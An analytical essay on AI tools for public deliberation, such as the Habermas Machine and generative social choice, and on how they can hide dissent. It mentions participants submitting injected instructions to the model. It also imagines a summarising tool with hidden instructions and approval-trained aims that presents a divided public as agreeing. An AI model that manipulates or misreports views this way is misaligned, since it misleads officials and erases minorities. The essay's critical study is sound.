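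Some people with a grievance will not join the discussion. *Deliberation Before The Revolution* (Fung, 2005) discusses the tension between persuasion and more forceful methods where power already decides many disputes. It draws on an essay by Young that stages an argument between a deliberative democrat and an activist. According to Drake (2007), in *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*, Young concludes that democratic theory needs both deliberation and activism. If householders boycott a consultation and picket the council offices instead, software that reads only submitted opinions has no record of their objection, and the agreement it finds may look stronger because they stayed away.

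### Agreeing about what the dispute is

Dryzek and Niemeyer try to reconcile the two camps by aiming for meta-consensus, which people can reach while still wanting different things. They distinguish three kinds:

| Kind of meta-consensus | What people accept | In the road dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The other side's values are legitimate | Access and habitat both matter |
| Epistemic | The other side's disputed beliefs are credible | It is reasonable to fear erosion, even if the evidence is uncertain |
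| Preference | Which options are acceptable and how they relate to one another | The options run from a sealed road to no road |

The third kind can help a group that still has to vote. In the dispute over the Bloomfield Track, the five options formed a line from most access to least: seal the road, upgrade it with gravel, stabilise the steep slopes, leave it alone, or close it. Suppose everyone has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Majority votes between pairs of options then cannot form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The group can therefore find an option that no other option beats, even though its members still want different things.

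A dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado shows that meta-consensus is possible between people who reject each other's way of life. The 60 to 70 participants included gay activists, people with AIDS and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists wanted to treat AIDS as a public health issue, and the fundamentalists insisted it was a moral one. Over a series of meetings with a mediator, each side realised it would not change the other's values. They eventually agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit the range of moral views in a community. Their plan included moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for gay people, which the fundamentalists disliked.

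The Colorado agreement openly recorded a disagreement and built a policy around it, but the fundamentalists still believed the state should deny gay people legal protection. Mouffe holds that democrats should challenge differences that imply subordination, so she might object to treating those values as legitimate. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that every meta-consensus excludes something, and would not want one to include Nazi values or crackpot science. Someone still has to decide which values qualify, and people can disagree about that too.

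### Can the Habermas Machine report a disagreement?

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, the political theorist Nicolás Palomo Hernández applies this debate to AI, arguing that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as necessary as well as desirable. Because its only product is an agreed text, he says, the process cannot conclude that people hold irreconcilable positions, and a session without agreement counts as a failure. Habermas, by contrast, thinks a discussion can be worthwhile even if it ends without agreement.

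The designers acknowledged in their *Science* paper that "a plurality of views may persist" after deliberation, and more than 60% of groups in one of their cohorts were still not unanimous after using the machine. But the remaining division appeared in people's survey answers, and the group statement did not have to mention it, so a minister who received only the statement might never learn of it.

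A group statement could, in principle, describe the disagreement. One draft might read "We disagree about the road: some of us put access first, and others put the forest first". Whether it won would depend on the election. Suppose everyone in a group of five ranks their own position first and this description second:

| Views in the group | Result |
|---|---|
| Three want the road, two want no road | "Build the road" beats the description by 3 votes to 2 |
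| Two want the road, two want no road, one wants a clinic instead | The description beats the road and "no road" by 3 to 2, and the clinic by 4 to 1 |

A majority can therefore outvote an accurate description of the dispute. Even without a majority camp, the description would compete with drafts such as "Patients should reach hospital sooner", which everyone might like better. The software selects for endorsement, so a text gains no advantage by telling an outsider more about the disagreement. Palomo Hernández goes too far when he says that the design rules out ending with an accurate description, but he is right that it does little to encourage one.

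A statement can also win high endorsement from people who accept it reluctantly. Dryzek and Niemeyer point out that environmentalists in a mediation may accept "responsible development" because they expect irresponsible development otherwise, not because they have come to want development. Participants in the Habermas Machine likewise choose among the drafts they are given, and may rank one highly only because the others were worse.

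Palomo Hernández's second objection is to how the experiment's questions were chosen and worded. A language model generated them from examples written by the designers, who, he notes, did not publish precise criteria for filtering them. The wording of an example could also carry an assumption. One asked whether it would be a good idea to "further increase" corporate taxes, which may suggest that they have already gone up a lot. He complains that the examples included horoscopes but not the regulation of large technology companies.

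Palomo Hernández argues that this violates the basic democratic requirement that people should be able to challenge anything, including the procedure itself. A model that looks for "potentially divisive" questions may also miss subjects that ought to be reopened even though everyone appears to agree on them. This is a fair criticism of the experiment but, as he concedes, a weaker criticism of the machine, because another convener could let participants choose their own questions.

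Some of his other charges are weaker. He calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian because it selects the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, but that describes the 2022 version, and the 2024 version holds a ranked-choice election. He also says that the machine treats its final statement as closed to further debate. Nothing in the procedure prevents people from reopening the question later, although a government that commissioned the statement might not want them to.

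The philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra, writing in Communications of the ACM, worries that people who see the AI's statements as neutral will examine them less critically. The system would then become "a consensus machine". He also points out that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another. Participants might have accepted the same wording and still thought just as badly of their opponents.

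### OpenAI's experiments in participation

The preference for agreement extends beyond one machine. In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, studied the teams' reports and contacted several of the teams. They identify six assumptions behind the programme, including that participants should reach consensus on principles for a model to follow. Most of the projects were variations on Polis.

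The search for consensus partly reflects a technical need. In a training method called constitutional AI, developers give a model a written list of principles, so they need a list that people can agree on. The Meaning Alignment Institute tried to find values shared across party lines by using a chatbot to ask people why they favoured a course of action. But Moats and Ganguly doubt that a value such as "The wisdom of elders is important" would specify what a model should do, even if Republicans and Democrats both endorsed it.

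The Case Law for AI team asked people to choose between responses to specific situations, such as a user whose guest refuses to leave an apartment. Recursive Public, led by vTaiwan and the research institute Chatham House, started from the concern that emphasising consensus too much could hide the variety of views. It used language models to sort statements by theme and display them as a map. Representatives of vTaiwan said that they use such statements to start in-person negotiations, which makes a premature agreement less likely to become final.

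Moats and Ganguly also ran a small exercise with teachers in Kolkata, recruited through personal contacts. They expected the teachers to complain that ChatGPT's quiz questions were too Western. The teachers were more worried that if schools across the country used similar AI-written questions, students would learn to predict them. A few conversations cannot show what teachers in general think, but an early vote on the researchers' own list of concerns might have missed this worry about predictable questions. Moats and Ganguly add that an open discussion should leave participants free to conclude that they do not need AI at all.

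### Feeding an argument or replacing it

In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, a 2026 essay in Noema magazine, Wichers distinguishes tools that feed into democratic conflict from tools that replace it. Her example of the first is a chatbot that Team Mirai, a new Japanese party, used before a 2026 election. It answered more than 38,000 questions about the party's proposals and collected over 6,000 suggestions. Many voters wanted relief from rising prices, but a significant minority doubted other parties' promises to cut the consumption tax, partly because the tax funds social programmes. Team Mirai chose to represent these sceptics and won 11 seats with almost 7% of the vote.

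The chatbot helped the party find a disagreement that its rivals had neglected. Politicians then took a side, and voters could reward or punish them for it. Wichers puts the Habermas Machine in the second category. She draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality can conflict in ways that nobody can resolve. She argues that designing a system to optimise for agreement settles what democracy is for before anyone logs on, and that the losing side has no formal way to challenge that decision. She thinks a better objective or more careful training would not solve the problem.

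Wichers's distinction is useful, but it depends on how an institution uses a tool as well as on the tool's design. She approves of citizens' assemblies and vTaiwan because political actors still make the final judgement. A parliament could treat a Habermas Machine statement in the same way, as one document to argue about, but a party could use a chatbot like Team Mirai's to decide which complaints to ignore. Wichers notes that Team Mirai's published code included a list of blocked terms, which limited what the chatbot would say on some issues.

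### What agreement is good for

Even critics of consensus need some agreement. The Habermas Machine's designers call agreement a prerequisite for acting collectively. That is too strong if it means that everyone must support every decision. A council can build a road that many residents oppose, but it still needs most of them to accept its right to decide, or they will dispute every contract and planning order.

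Looking for agreement can also correct a false impression of division. There is evidence that partisans overestimate how extreme their opponents are. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite psychological research from the 1970s which found that people widely accept the same basic values and differ mainly in how they rank them. In the Bloomfield case, no participant was hostile to the environment or to the local community, before or after deliberation, but many thought at first that helping one must harm the other. Political campaigners can encourage such beliefs. James Watt, a former US Secretary of the Interior, once distinguished between Americans and environmentalists. People who know they share values may look harder for a policy that serves both sides' concerns, though shared values do not settle which policy to choose.

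People don't necessarily speak more freely without software either. Moats and Ganguly note that focus groups and citizens' assemblies tend to favour experienced participants or the loudest voices. At British public hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s, the rules of evidence sidelined activists who wanted to argue about cost instead of safety. Dryzek and Niemeyer mention radical groups of the same decade whose consensus decision-making could hide informal oppression by disallowing dissent. A shy villager might say more in a private text box than in the village hall, so a fair test would compare an AI mediator with the meeting it would replace.

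### When someone has to decide

A group that must decide has to stop talking at some point, and waiting for agreement favours whoever prefers things as they are. If the council will not act until everyone consents, the old track stays and the conservationists get their way without winning the argument. Searching for common ground may still produce an option that more people can live with. If it does not, the group can settle the matter by voting, without anyone pretending to agree.

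Ireland made a decision on abortion, one of the most divisive moral questions in politics, without full agreement. An assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens produced recommendations, and Wichers recounts that about 66% of voters approved them. The result also showed that about a third of voters were opposed.

There is much less reason to seek agreement if the aim is to learn what people think, and seeking it can distort the evidence. A council that wants to know how residents feel about a road should record their views before showing them a group statement, because some will move towards the majority view after reading it. For this purpose, the private opinions people write at the start of a Habermas Machine session are more useful than the text they endorse at the end.

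OpenAI's programme combined the two aims. A chatbot has to respond when a user asks about abortion, so its developer must eventually decide how. But OpenAI described the ten projects as a pilot with no binding force, and Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation Popvox compared such exercises to "market research". Since no decision was due, the teams could have given OpenAI a full account of where people disagreed. The company could then have considered which disagreements needed a single rule and which it could leave to users' settings.

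## What can designers do to keep disagreement visible?

One project, partly funded by OpenAI's participation programme, publishes several statements that may contradict one another instead of a single text for everyone to endorse. Other designers report when a group fails to agree, let people correct the software's inferences about them, or help people argue better without writing for them. These safeguards address different ways disagreement can be lost, and researchers have tested only some of them with real participants.

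### Several statements instead of one

A single group statement has little room for opposing positions, so the process of choosing it tends to remove them. Sara Fish and colleagues designed an alternative in *Generative Social Choice*. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of voting, and it usually assumes a fixed list of options. In their method, a language model writes the options. It also predicts how each person would rate any statement, using what that person has written. With *n* people and *k* statements to publish, the method works as follows:

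1. Find the statement that *n*/*k* people would all rate as highly as possible.
2. Add it to the list, and set aside the *n*/*k* people who like it most.
3. Repeat with the people who are left until the list has *k* statements.

Suppose the council with the disputed forest road publishes four statements for 100 residents, or one for every 25 people:

| Round | Residents left | Statement | People it represents |
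|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | "Build the road, because patients cannot wait" | 25 villagers |
| 2 | 75 | "Build no road, because we cannot replace the forest" | 25 conservationists |
| 3 | 50 | "Build the road, because the village needs trade" | 25 other villagers |
| 4 | 25 | "Open a clinic instead, and take nobody's home" | 13 people who want a clinic and 12 householders on the route |

A reader of this list learns that the village is divided and roughly how large each side is. The method assigns statements to the most united groups first, so the householders have to share the last statement with whoever else is left. Here the two groups happen to be compatible, but they might not have been.

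Fish and colleagues prove that the list would satisfy balanced justified representation if the model worked perfectly. This property protects large like-minded groups and gives them space in proportion to their size. But real models make mistakes. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

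The main test, in August 2024, was about abortion. The method produced five statements from the written opinions of 100 US residents. Three supported legal abortion and one opposed it. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated all five, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating of the matched statements was as high as possible. Eighty-four people said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

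This is a good result on such a divisive subject, but the selection method explains only part of it. The researchers also gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked it for five statements. With the same kind of matching, 78 people had given their matched statement one of the top two ratings, so most of the benefit may come from publishing five statements instead of one. Because the researchers matched people after seeing their ratings, the result shows that the list had a good statement for nearly everyone, not that people approved of the list as a whole.

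The method had a clearer advantage in protecting neglected groups. The researchers looked for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement from the other list. The largest such group was five people for the researchers' own list and nine for the plain GPT-4o list. The five gave the top rating to a statement that abortion should be a crime in all cases. A group needed 20 members to be entitled to one of the five statements, so neither group was large enough.

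Early drafts sometimes avoided the question by calling abortion "a sensitive and controversial topic". The team added a filter for statements that took no position, although none of the drafts in the main test triggered it.

Publishing several statements takes readers longer and leaves a government without a single text to act on. In a second *Generative Social Choice* paper, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) try to limit the reading time by letting the convener set a total number of words, which the software divides among as many statements as it needs. They also prove a weaker guarantee that still holds when the model's predictions are somewhat wrong.

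Their rule also divides the words in proportion to support, so if nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, the majority's view gets nine-tenths of the words. The system did better than four simpler methods on sets of drug reviews and opinions from a Polis consultation. However, the researchers based that comparison on a language model's predictions and did not ask the people who had written the texts.

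Predictions can look accurate and still misrepresent a group. If 90 of 100 people agree with a statement, a model that predicts "agree" for everybody is right 90% of the time but wrongly shows the group as unanimous. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) examines four consultations with more than 90,000 participants and finds that models with similar accuracy for individuals differed substantially in how well they preserved the pattern of consensus, conflict and minority support. A convener therefore needs to know a model's accuracy for people in the minority as well as its average accuracy.

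For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a final check they call "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the AI's statements and on statements written by other participants. The convener would adopt the AI's list only if the votes revealed no large group that a participant's statement would have represented better. This would catch many of the model's mistakes, but it would require another round of voting.

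### Reporting that a group did not agree

A list of opposing statements shows that people disagree, but it may not show which arguments divide them. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a system for policymakers that treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. AI agents debate a policy in these steps:

1. A language model proposes the kinds of people the policy would affect. It gives each agent a demographic identity and a set of values, unless the user supplies them.
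2. The agents make proposals and object to one another's. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and the software treats an unanswered objection as conceded.
3. The software maps the arguments and checks which proposals survive the objections. Where the agents cannot settle a disagreement, it describes what divides them.
4. The report judges each position by several standards, such as different ethical traditions and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

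Making agents quote the argument they object to is a useful idea for any AI mediator. Readers can then see exactly what is in dispute, whereas in an ordinary summary they might read only that "some participants had concerns".

However, no member of the public takes part in KITA AI's debate. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the results are not a consultation of the population, and they report no test with participants. The debate could also show a division that does not exist among residents. In Flechtner's pilot, agents with assigned personas expressed more varied views than real assembly members did. If the first step leaves out a group, the later steps cannot recover its arguments. A policymaker could use KITA AI to prepare questions for a consultation, but not to measure how many residents hold each view.

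*EJAI* (2026) applies a similar idea to disputes over data centres and environmental justice. Two AI personas receive the same evidence, the second responds to the first, and the system sets out the exchange in a "deliberation matrix". Its benchmark includes a measure called Non-Collapse because the designers want the record to preserve disagreements over values. This system also relies on simulated positions.

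Real participants could approve a statement that records both their agreement and their disagreement. Tessler and colleagues, who built the Habermas Machine, suggest the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" but have not tested it. Such a statement can lose the ranked vote, so a convener who wants the disagreement on record would have to require this form.

The convener could also add a line below the statement showing people's positions, such as "Three of the five support the road, compared with two at the start." The Habermas Machine's experiment already collected such positions.

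### Letting people correct the system

People who use the Habermas Machine can criticise the winning statement, but they cannot see the predictions that eliminated most of the other drafts. Tessler and colleagues propose three ways to make such mistakes easier to find. All three are only proposals, which they have not tested:

- Show people their predicted preferences and let them correct any errors.
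- Ask a person follow-up questions when the model is unsure what they would prefer.
- Merge the statements of small groups in stages that participants can inspect.

The model might predict, for example, that the householder whose mother died in the house would rank "Build the road and pay fair compensation" first. If she saw this prediction, she could move the draft to the bottom of her ranking before the simulated election. A follow-up question, such as "Would compensation change your view?", might prevent the mistake.

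With 32 drafts, each person would have to check a predicted ranking of 32 texts, which would use up much of the time the software saves. The system could show people only the predictions that might change the winner. A larger language model would not necessarily make the predictions more accurate. In the 2024 experiment, a small and fairly old model trained on participants' own rankings predicted preferences better than a large general-purpose one.

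The system described in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a working example. It was designed to support "losers' consent", meaning that people accept a decision as fair even though they wanted a different one. An AI interviewed people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work-related policies, such as the minimum wage. A language model then predicted how strongly each person would support a proposal. Users could see everyone's predicted position on a map, listen to extracts from the interviews, and click "Disagree with prediction?" to correct their own position.

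In a randomised experiment with 181 people, those who used the map trusted the process more, saw the decisions as more legitimate and said they understood others better, even though everyone was shown decisions that went against their stated preferences. The map did not consistently make people more curious about one another or more willing to talk, partly because it sometimes drew attention to their divisions, but a safeguard against false consensus is meant to make real divisions easier to see.

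The experiment tested the whole map, so it does not show how much the correction button helped. Greater trust also does not prove that a process deserves it, since a council could use moving interviews to win acceptance for a decision it had already made. Correction tools work only if people use them, and few people on Habermolt did.

Merging in stages would make omissions easier to trace. In the plan for 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables, a resident would need to read only three texts: the statement from her own table, the one from her cluster of ten tables, and the final one. If her table's statement mentions the burial ground on the route and her cluster's does not, she knows the objection was lost when the ten tables' statements were merged. She would still need someone to complain to and a right to have the cluster's statement reconsidered.

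If one person at each of many tables raises the same objection, merging can still lose it. To prevent this, each table could pass on a list of the objections missing from its statement, and software could count how often each one appears. The lists would be long, and people would have to check that the software had not combined different objections.

Tessler and colleagues also suggest having a second AI system criticise the first one's statements. They cite research from 2022 in which AI-written criticism helped people find more flaws in summaries. Such criticism could help a convener who has no time to compare a statement with 1,000 opinions, although two similar models might overlook the same flaws.

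### Helping people talk without steering them

Designers can also protect disagreement by letting group members speak for themselves and using AI only to help them express their views. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an early trial of this approach using GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. The trial, held in October 2022 with 1,574 participants, paired Americans who disagreed about gun regulation for an online chat. In some pairs, one person received suggestions for rewording a message before sending it.

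The assistant could suggest restating the other person's point, making the message more polite, or acknowledging the other view as legitimate without agreeing with it, for instance by writing "I can see you care a lot about this issue". People could edit or ignore the suggestions, and they accepted about two-thirds.

The partners of people who had the assistant reported better conversations. Both people in each pair became more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views. Neither changed position on gun policy, which was what Argyle and colleagues had intended and predicted. The trial shows that AI can improve a conversation without producing agreement. Its main weakness is that only 44% of participants were in a chat that ran to full length. The partners also felt better understood partly because of sentences that software wrote.

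In their trial of AI-guided self-reflection, Haiwen Li, Manon Revel and colleagues kept AI out of the group discussion. Each of the 391 groups of three discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or ending federal funding for public broadcasters. Beforehand, participants spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, answering similar questions in writing on their own, or watching an unrelated video.

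The chatbot asked people what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Its instructions included "Do not try to make the participant less extreme". It was also instructed not to praise or criticise anyone's position, or invent counterarguments just to challenge people. These rules matter because a chatbot that nudged everyone towards the centre could create agreement before the group had met.

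The gain in discussion quality over the video, 0.31 standard deviations, means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the middle video group. The improvement appeared only in groups whose members had disagreed beforehand. The trial also measured how people's opinions moved on a seven-point scale:

| | Chatbot | Written reflection | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
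| Average change over the whole session, in either direction | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| How far the discussion narrowed the gap between a group's most distant members | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

People who used the chatbot tended to change their minds earlier, but by the end they had moved no further than anyone else. The direction of change did not differ between the three conditions. This is good evidence that the chatbot did not push people towards a particular answer on these policies, though it does not rule out subtler steering on other subjects.

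The last row is harder to interpret. Groups that had used the chatbot converged most during the discussion, perhaps because their members understood one another better, or because they tried harder to agree. The quality score gives credit for building consensus, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. The same language model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it might have favoured the style of argument it had encouraged, although the researchers checked its scores against another model and, for 108 messages, against human judgement.

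### Practising on recorded voices

*Agora* is designed to train people to find consensus. It uses recorded AI-led interviews with 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should prefer domestic workers. A user writes a policy, and a language model predicts how strongly each of the 90 would support it. The user can listen to interview extracts that explain a person's likely reaction, revise the policy and see how support changes.

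In the test, 44 university students tried to win as much predicted support as possible, with a $50 bonus for the most successful. Some used the full system, while the others saw how support was distributed but could not hear anyone's reasons. Students with the full system rated their understanding of other people at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.72 for the others. Their policies were also much more likely to acknowledge opposing views.

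Both groups of students raised predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%. Some of those who couldn't see the reasons did so by making their policies vague. One described adding words that "mask the meaning of the statement itself". Even a student with the full system concluded that "the less you say, it seems better", and the full system did not make policies significantly more specific.

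Agora can help people notice disagreement, but they also learn how to hide it by trying to meet its target. The Polis data gave little reason to think vague statements win more cross-group support, and the support in Agora was only predicted. The model had matched interviewees' stated positions 82% of the time on two original policies, but nobody asked them about the students' drafts. The model may have overestimated their support for the vague wording. A convener who trusted such predictions would be misled whether or not the interviewees would have supported the drafts. The designers suggest giving users feedback on the quality of a statement as well as its predicted support.

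### Whose dissent counts?

Each of these safeguards requires someone to decide which disagreements deserve attention. KITA AI lets a model or its user choose which groups have an agent. In generative social choice, the number of statements determines how large a group must be to be guaranteed representation. The five people who wanted abortion to be a crime in all cases were too few for that guarantee when the list had five statements, but a list of 20 would have covered them.

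Making it easier for small groups to be heard also makes it easier for organised ones. Suppose 1,000 people take part in the consultation about the road, and 12 of them are householders on the route. The list would need at least 84 statements to guarantee the householders a place, and few people would read one that long. A timber company that persuaded 50 employees to take part would qualify for one place on a list of 20 and could claim four on a list of 84.

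Checking identities would keep out fake accounts but not the 50 employees, who are real people with a right to take part and may sincerely want the road. Tessler and colleagues point out that a designer could change the Habermas Machine's voting rule to give minorities more weight. They also acknowledge that some participants might learn to manipulate the system through repeated use. If minorities had extra weight, supporters of the road could gain influence by writing as if they were a neglected minority.

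AI systems add another weakness, because participants can submit instructions to the model along with their opinions. Fish and colleagues warn that their method needs protection against such attacks before anyone uses it for important decisions. A filter might stop them, but it could also reject an angry or unusual submission from someone with a real objection, so a person should review what it removes.

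The council could instead reserve a statement for the householders, since they would lose their homes. That would protect them without a list of 84 statements, but the council would have to judge who has most at stake. The timber company could reply that its employees might lose their jobs, and no voting rule can determine which loss matters more.

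## Who should oversee AI in public deliberation?

A council weighing the householders' homes against the timber company's jobs may not be neutral. If it already wants the road, a report of broad agreement will make the road easier to build. The council usually also writes the question, chooses the software and publishes the result. Good design can't remove this conflict of interest, because the council is free to choose a worse design. Someone independent therefore needs to see the original comments and have the power to hold back a misleading summary before anyone acts on it. The EU's AI Act does not require this for an ordinary consultation, and most of the proposals for oversight give nobody that power.

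### Why errors go unnoticed

Many people regard AI output as neutral and accept it without scrutiny, according to the OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation*. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments.) People are also poor judges of bias in their own favour. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which participants thought chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased and chatbots that disagreed were biased, although both were equally biased in opposite directions. A mayor who likes a summary is therefore unlikely to notice its flaws.

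In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Weinberg (2026) imagines a state government that receives 15,000 responses about healthcare in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Many of the Spanish speakers worry about care for undocumented residents, but the AI summary files their comments under "access and affordability". It also presents a split between supporters of rural clinics and urban hospitals as broad agreement on expanding healthcare. Neither the participants nor the organisers can easily detect these errors.

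At one minute per response, one person would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read all 15,000. A government could pay for that, though it would lose much of the time it had hoped to save by using AI, but a resident or a local journalist could not do it.

Residents may never find out that an AI summary left out their comments. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the OECD cites as a failure of AI in government, the authorities wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud. Unlike the residents, those families knew that something had happened to them, because the government demanded that they repay the money.

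Public bodies often lack the staff to question a vendor's claims. According to Weinberg, they commonly write loose specifications, accept accountability terms they cannot enforce, and waive or make poor use of their right to audit the software.

### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, including those meant to sway the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this category in May 2026. According to European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the draft sets two conditions: the system must be specifically intended to affect voters' choices or turnout, and people must be directly exposed to its output.

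An AI mediator would usually meet the second condition, because participants read the statements it writes. It would rarely meet the first, because an ordinary consultation is neither an election nor a referendum. A tool built for ordinary consultations therefore falls outside this category, even if it badly misreports what people said.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples on both sides of the line. Systems that target political advertising, chatbots that try to persuade voters, and applications that match voters with parties are all high-risk. Systems that research agencies use to collect and present information objectively are not, provided that they only inform people and do not seek to influence an election. Consultation and deliberation tools appear on neither list, but the examples suggest how the rule would apply to them:

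| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a consultation about traffic, with no vote planned | No | There is no election or referendum |
| Publishing a neutral summary of residents' views before a referendum on the traffic plan | Probably not | The purpose is to inform |
| Running a chatbot that urges residents to vote for the plan | Yes | The purpose is to win votes |

The second case could be disputed, because a summary that reports broad support may sway voters. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider's intended purpose determines whether a tool is high-risk. A tool that a company sells as a neutral way of listening to residents would normally not qualify. The list of high-risk uses is also exhaustive, so the EU would have to amend it to cover consultation tools in general.

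Even a tool that did qualify as high-risk would not yet have to meet the duties for such systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has moved the start date for this part of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the duties include risk management, human oversight and registration in an EU database. Public authorities would also have to assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it.

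Some lighter duties in the Act do apply to consultations. Article 50 requires that people be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance company, says this rule, which the EU did not postpone, starts on 2 August 2026. Article 50 also requires a label on AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A city could therefore have an official review its AI summary and publish it without a label. Neither rule requires the city to show what happened to dissenting comments.

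A city can require more than the Act does by writing the extra requirements into the vendor's contract, and several current proposals depend on this.

### Who would check what

Weinberg's proposals are the most specific. Before a public body uses a summarising tool, independent testers would check whether it preserves dissenting and rare contributions about as well as people do without AI. A tool that failed could not be used in public deliberation. Public bodies would employ staff who could audit the software, and would renew a vendor's contract only after a meaningful audit. Participants would see how the tool had categorised and weighted their contributions, and would correct the summary before it went to decision-makers.

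Testers can easily compare the tool's summary of 100 comments with a human one, but people can't easily summarise 15,000, and a tool that includes a rare view when summarising the small set may omit it when summarising the large one. To test the tool at full size, testers could add a known number of comments expressing a rare view to a large collection and check whether the view appears in the summary.

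In *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* (2026), DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, asks whether a tool leaves people better able to deliberate once it is gone, as practice with an abacus can leave someone better at arithmetic. DemocracyNext objects to giving an AI the transcripts and presenting its summary to the group as "what you said", because working out together what a discussion meant is part of deliberating. It accepts AI summaries as first drafts that participants question and rewrite. But researchers have yet to develop measures of the abilities it wants to protect. It also relies on commissioners and practitioners to resist easy savings, though the commissioners may themselves benefit from apparent agreement.

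Enríquez and colleagues want independent evaluators to judge platforms by the quality of deliberation instead of by user satisfaction, because users may prefer agreement to productive disagreement. This would be an improvement, but the measures they suggest include "consensus formation", and a platform could score well on that by producing a false consensus. They also call for methods that avoid false consensus, so an evaluator who followed all their advice would have to measure lost dissent as well.

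The OECD's *What can governments do?* recommends that governments tell people when they use AI in a consultation, publish registers of automated systems, commission audits and give people a way to complain. It also advises them to avoid contracts that tie them to one vendor, but governments may ignore any of these recommendations.

| Proposal | Who checks | When | Power to stop or correct |
|---|---|---|---|
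| Weinberg | Independent testers, public bodies' own auditors and participants | Before use, before the summary reaches decision-makers, and at contract renewal | Reject the tool, correct the summary or end the contract |
| DemNext | Commissioners, practitioners and participants | While designing and running the process | Participants can rewrite drafts, but nobody can compel the commissioner |
| Enríquez and colleagues | Independent evaluators | Not specified | None specified, though governments would require openness about AI use |
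| OECD | Governments and auditors | Throughout the system's life | A complaints process, if the government creates one |

### Five instruments in one city

Suppose a city asks residents whether to close its centre to private cars. The mayor has already promised to do it. About 6,000 people comment, and they are almost evenly divided. The city buys an AI tool, which reports that "residents want a cleaner, more accessible city centre". Four things have gone wrong:

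- The vendor's hidden instructions tell the model to concentrate on areas of agreement.
- The tool has filed 180 comments from disabled people who need to drive into the centre under "accessibility", without mentioning that they oppose the closure.
- The summary leaves out the even split over the closure itself.
- The city has chosen a tool that can produce only one statement, and the contract prevents outsiders from running it again.

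**Disclosure of the tool's objective and prompts** would expose the first fault, possibly before anyone comments. It might not reveal the others, since a model with harmless instructions can still omit a rare view. Enríquez and colleagues point out that a system could be completely open about how it works and still be manipulative. The vendor would also have to disclose what it trained the model to achieve, because a model trained to win approval may produce agreement even if no prompt tells it to.

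**An independent audit** would probably find the second and third faults. If an auditor read 300 comments chosen at random, about nine would come from the disabled drivers. The sample would also show that opinion on the closure was close to evenly split, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. But if only 12 residents had raised an objection, the sample would have a 54% chance of including none of them (0.95¹²). The auditor could search all the comments for unusual objections, but would need some idea of what to look for.

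The audit also has to come before the council votes. If it comes afterwards, the city may already have signed the building contracts.

**Participants' sign-off on the final text** might reveal the missing split, depending on what they are asked. Many opponents of the closure also want a cleaner, more accessible centre, so they could honestly say they agree with the summary. The city would learn more by asking "Does this leave out anything important?" It would also have to report how many people replied. If 600 of the 6,000 responded and 540 approved, the city could announce 90% approval although only 9% of participants had approved. A low response rate is a realistic worry, since very few Habermolt users ever corrected their agents' opinions.

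**A published minority report** would let opponents put their case in their own words next to the summary, much as appeal courts publish dissenting judgments. The council could no longer claim it did not know about the split. But the 180 disabled drivers commented separately and may not know there are 180 of them. Someone with access to all the comments, such as the auditor, would first have to find them and invite them to write.

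**Public control over the choice of tool** could prevent the fourth fault. A panel of residents and councillors might refuse to buy software that produces only one statement or that outsiders cannot test. This works only if the panel is independent of the mayor, because a city that owns its software can write misleading instructions as easily as a company can. Open-source software helps outsiders check a tool, but the OECD warns that the term "open source" can be misleading for AI. A vendor may publish its code and keep the model or training data secret.

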